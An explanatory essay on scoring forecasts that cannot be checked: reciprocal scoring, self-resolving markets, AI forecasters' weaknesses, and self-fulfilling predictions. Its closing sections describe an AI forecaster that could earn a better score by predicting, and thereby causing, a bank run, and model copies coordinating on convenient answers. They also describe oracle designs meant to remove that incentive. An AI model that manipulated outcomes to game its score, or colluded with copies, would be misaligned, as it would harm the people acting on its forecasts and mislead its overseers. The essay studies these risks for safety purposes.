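
Alexander reports that about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't say how the systems compared with an average smart person. Alexander gives no figures and doesn't name the models, so it is hard to tell from his account how large the gap was or how much of it remains.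 The institute is working on a benchmark that should measure it better.

The same experts suggested building causal forecasts out of conditional ones. An AI system would forecast deaths with and without a mandate for every combination of relevant circumstances, such as whether the wave is severe or mild. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for a machine. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. The method would solve the mask example only if the severity of the wave were among the circumstances. Adding the wrong circumstances can also make the comparison misleading. If the list included whether most people wear masks, the comparison would miss much of the mandate's effect, because a mandate works by getting people to wear them.

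The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can see what happens with and without the change. This provides an answer key for what-if questions, but only about a simulated world. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be similar in the game and in reality, which is possible but untested.

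### Paying forecasters to predict one another

To estimate a policy's causal effect, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters directly how many people would die if the government introduced it immediately and everything else stayed the same. Because this question never resolves, they score the answers against other forecasters' answers. In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other group's median.

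The method depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a stable Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If each forecaster expects the others to work hard and answer accurately, the best way to match them is to do the same.

Forecasters who are scored by other forecasters can also coordinate on inaccurate answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious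 work, only the third outcome is stable, assuming that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer.

A forecaster may also know something that the other group probably doesn't, and can then expect a better score by ignoring it. The paper recommends large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The organisers can keep team membership secret to discourage friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

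### A test with known outcomes

To see whether the method reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues tried it on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, a lottery decided who won.

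The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better. The main measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second also uses the low and high estimates.

| Group | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
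| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two groups paid for accuracy did not differ significantly on the main measure (p = 0.40), but the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Both did better than the lottery group on both measures, so people seem to try harder or take more care when they expect to be compared with good forecasters.

The experiment's design favored the method in one respect. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they had an incentive to give accurate reference answers, even though the participants were only trying to match them. When a question never resolves, neither group can be scored against a real outcome.

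### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study removed it. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters spent two weeks estimating American Covid deaths for 2020, first as things stood and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median estimates.

The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020. They expected the mask mandate alone to save about 30,000, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost none that year. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

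This agreement shows that the method gives stable answers, as Karger and colleagues argue. It is weaker evidence that the answers were right, because the forecasters were paid to agree and had access to the same published models and news.

The forecasts of deaths under existing policies could be checked, and they were too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. The error of about 99,000 is more than twice the largest effect the forecasters estimated for any policy. The actual figure was close to their 75th percentile, though, so the forecast wasn't unreasonable. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

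A low baseline doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong. If every policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, expecting too few deaths makes all the policies look less valuable but doesn't change their ranking. Later research gives the ranking mixed support. One European study also found that limits on large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical stay-at-home order was stricter than most real American ones.

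After the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of about 15%.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) prove in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that, under certain conditions, honest forecasters have nothing to gain by lying in a scheme of this kind. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a probability. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. When it does, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome to score the earlier ones.

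If a forecaster moves the market from probability *m* to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, her payment is

*r* log(*q*/*m*) + (1 − *r*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*)].

Suppose a forecaster moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the last forecast is 80%, she earns about 0.17, and if it is 40%, she loses about 0.17. Using the last forecast makes sense because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and has some information of her own.

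The obvious danger is that a forecaster will mislead the person who marks her. In the paper's example, a forecaster's private information could lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, and in fact it leads her to 49%. Only one person follows, with almost no information of his own. If she claims 99%, he will believe her and say about 99% too, and two extreme forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. (The example uses a simpler payment that ignores the previous forecast.)

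The remedy is to put enough people between her and the last forecaster that their information outweighs her lie. People too close to the end receive a flat fee instead of a score. The number needed depends on how much each person knows. If everyone has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time, the paper's formula shows that 45 later clues are enough to guarantee that the last forecast she expects, on average, is within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee requires 461.

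Honesty is then an *equilibrium*: nobody can do better by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof requires that:

- everyone is perfectly rational, cares only about the average payment and knows this of the others;
- they all start from the same probabilities before seeing their clues;
- every clue carries at least some minimum amount of information;
- once we fix the true answer, one person's clue tells us nothing more about another's.

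The scheme also has other equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know, although all but the first forecaster then earn nothing from the scoring rule. In another, everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these equilibria less plausible, and say that the most important next step is to test the scheme on people.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a more sceptical review, discusses an ordinary market that predicted 75% of a set of scientific replications correctly. The organisers settled it at its own final prices because the replications were taking too long. The review does not count that accuracy as evidence for self-settling markets, because the traders had expected real results to decide their bets. It argues that a market known from the start to settle at its own price would be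 a bubble, with nothing to anchor the price.

### When everyone is wrong together

Two forecasters who trust the same flawed study might both put 90% on the claim that closing schools saved at least 10,000 lives. Reciprocal scoring would give both a perfect score, because each predicted the other's forecast exactly.

Now one of them discovers the flaw, and her own probability falls to 40%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has found it too and will also say 40%. Otherwise he will still say 90%. If her penalty is the squared distance from his answer, her best report is

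0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90% = 75%.

Her expected penalty is 0.05 if she reports 75% and 0.18 if she reports what she believes. The scheme therefore rewards her for hiding most of the mistake she found, whereas scoring against a real outcome would have rewarded her for finding it.

The self-resolving market also fails when forecasters share evidence, because their clues are no longer independent. Suppose three forecasters have all read the same study, of a kind that is right 70% of the time, and each assumes that the others are relying on something different. Starting from 50%, the first moves the market to 70%, the second to 84% and the third to 93%. The right figure is still 70%, because there is only one study. Later forecasters who have also read it will push the price higher, and they will be rewarded because they are scored against the last forecast.

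This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fill both groups with AI models. Models trained on much the same text by similar methods are likely to share false beliefs, and copies of one model share nearly all of them. Large teams don't solve the problem either. If 50 copies either all find a fact or all miss it, the chance that the team misses it is 90%, instead of 0.5% for independent forecasters. Keeping membership secret won't stop copies from coordinating, since they can arrive at the same convenient answer without communicating. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could put trusted forecasters at the end of the market. These might be people or models with separate sources of evidence, but the organiser would have to know that their evidence really was separate.

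Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. For extinction from AI, the result would depend heavily on the choice of panel, since the AI experts' median estimate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'. A forecaster paid to match either group would have reported something close to that group's figure, regardless of her own view. The method can encourage careful work within a school of thought, but it can't show which school is right.

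### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that resolves can also be a poor test of the forecaster's judgment if people act on it. Suppose the customers of a sound bank all follow a famous AI forecaster. If it gives the bank a 5% chance of failing this month, they leave their money where it is, and the chance really is 5%. If it forecasts a 99% chance, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are self-confirming. A forecaster that gave a hundred such banks a 99% chance of failing would have excellent calibration, even though its forecasts caused almost all of them to fail.

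The panic would even give the forecaster a better expected Brier score. A forecaster that states the true probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), and normally it can't change *p*. Here it can choose between 5%, with an expected score of 0.0475, and 99%, with a better expected score of 0.0099, so a system that optimised only its score would predict the failure.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because we acted on them. If an accurate warning of an epidemic leads people to prevent it, the warning will look like a bad forecast.

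In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a way round both problems for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. With a proper scoring rule, its best answer is therefore the one that would be right if nobody read it. The oracle gains nothing by starting a bank run, because no customer sees the forecasts that are scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces what can affect the reward and reaches the same conclusion, because nothing that happens when people read the answer can affect it.

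Hiding some answers at random allows the what-if question "What would happen if nobody read this forecast?" to resolve. The question is causal, and because chance alone decides which answers stay hidden, no common cause can distort the result the way the severity of the wave did with masks.

The answers people do read may then turn out wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but investors would have learned less from it about the company's own prospects.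 This kind of error is harmless in a warning, because people want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

The scheme also requires something to settle the question when the answer stays hidden, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors would then actually test it. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the device hides 1% of them, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000. The later design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so real answers don't have to be hidden, but the forecasts then depend on how good that model is.

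The users also can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's forecast. The same problem would arise if thousands of the bank's customers asked copies of one popular model the same question. The organisers would have to hide the forecast from all of them at once, because if they hid only one reply, the other customers would still read theirs.
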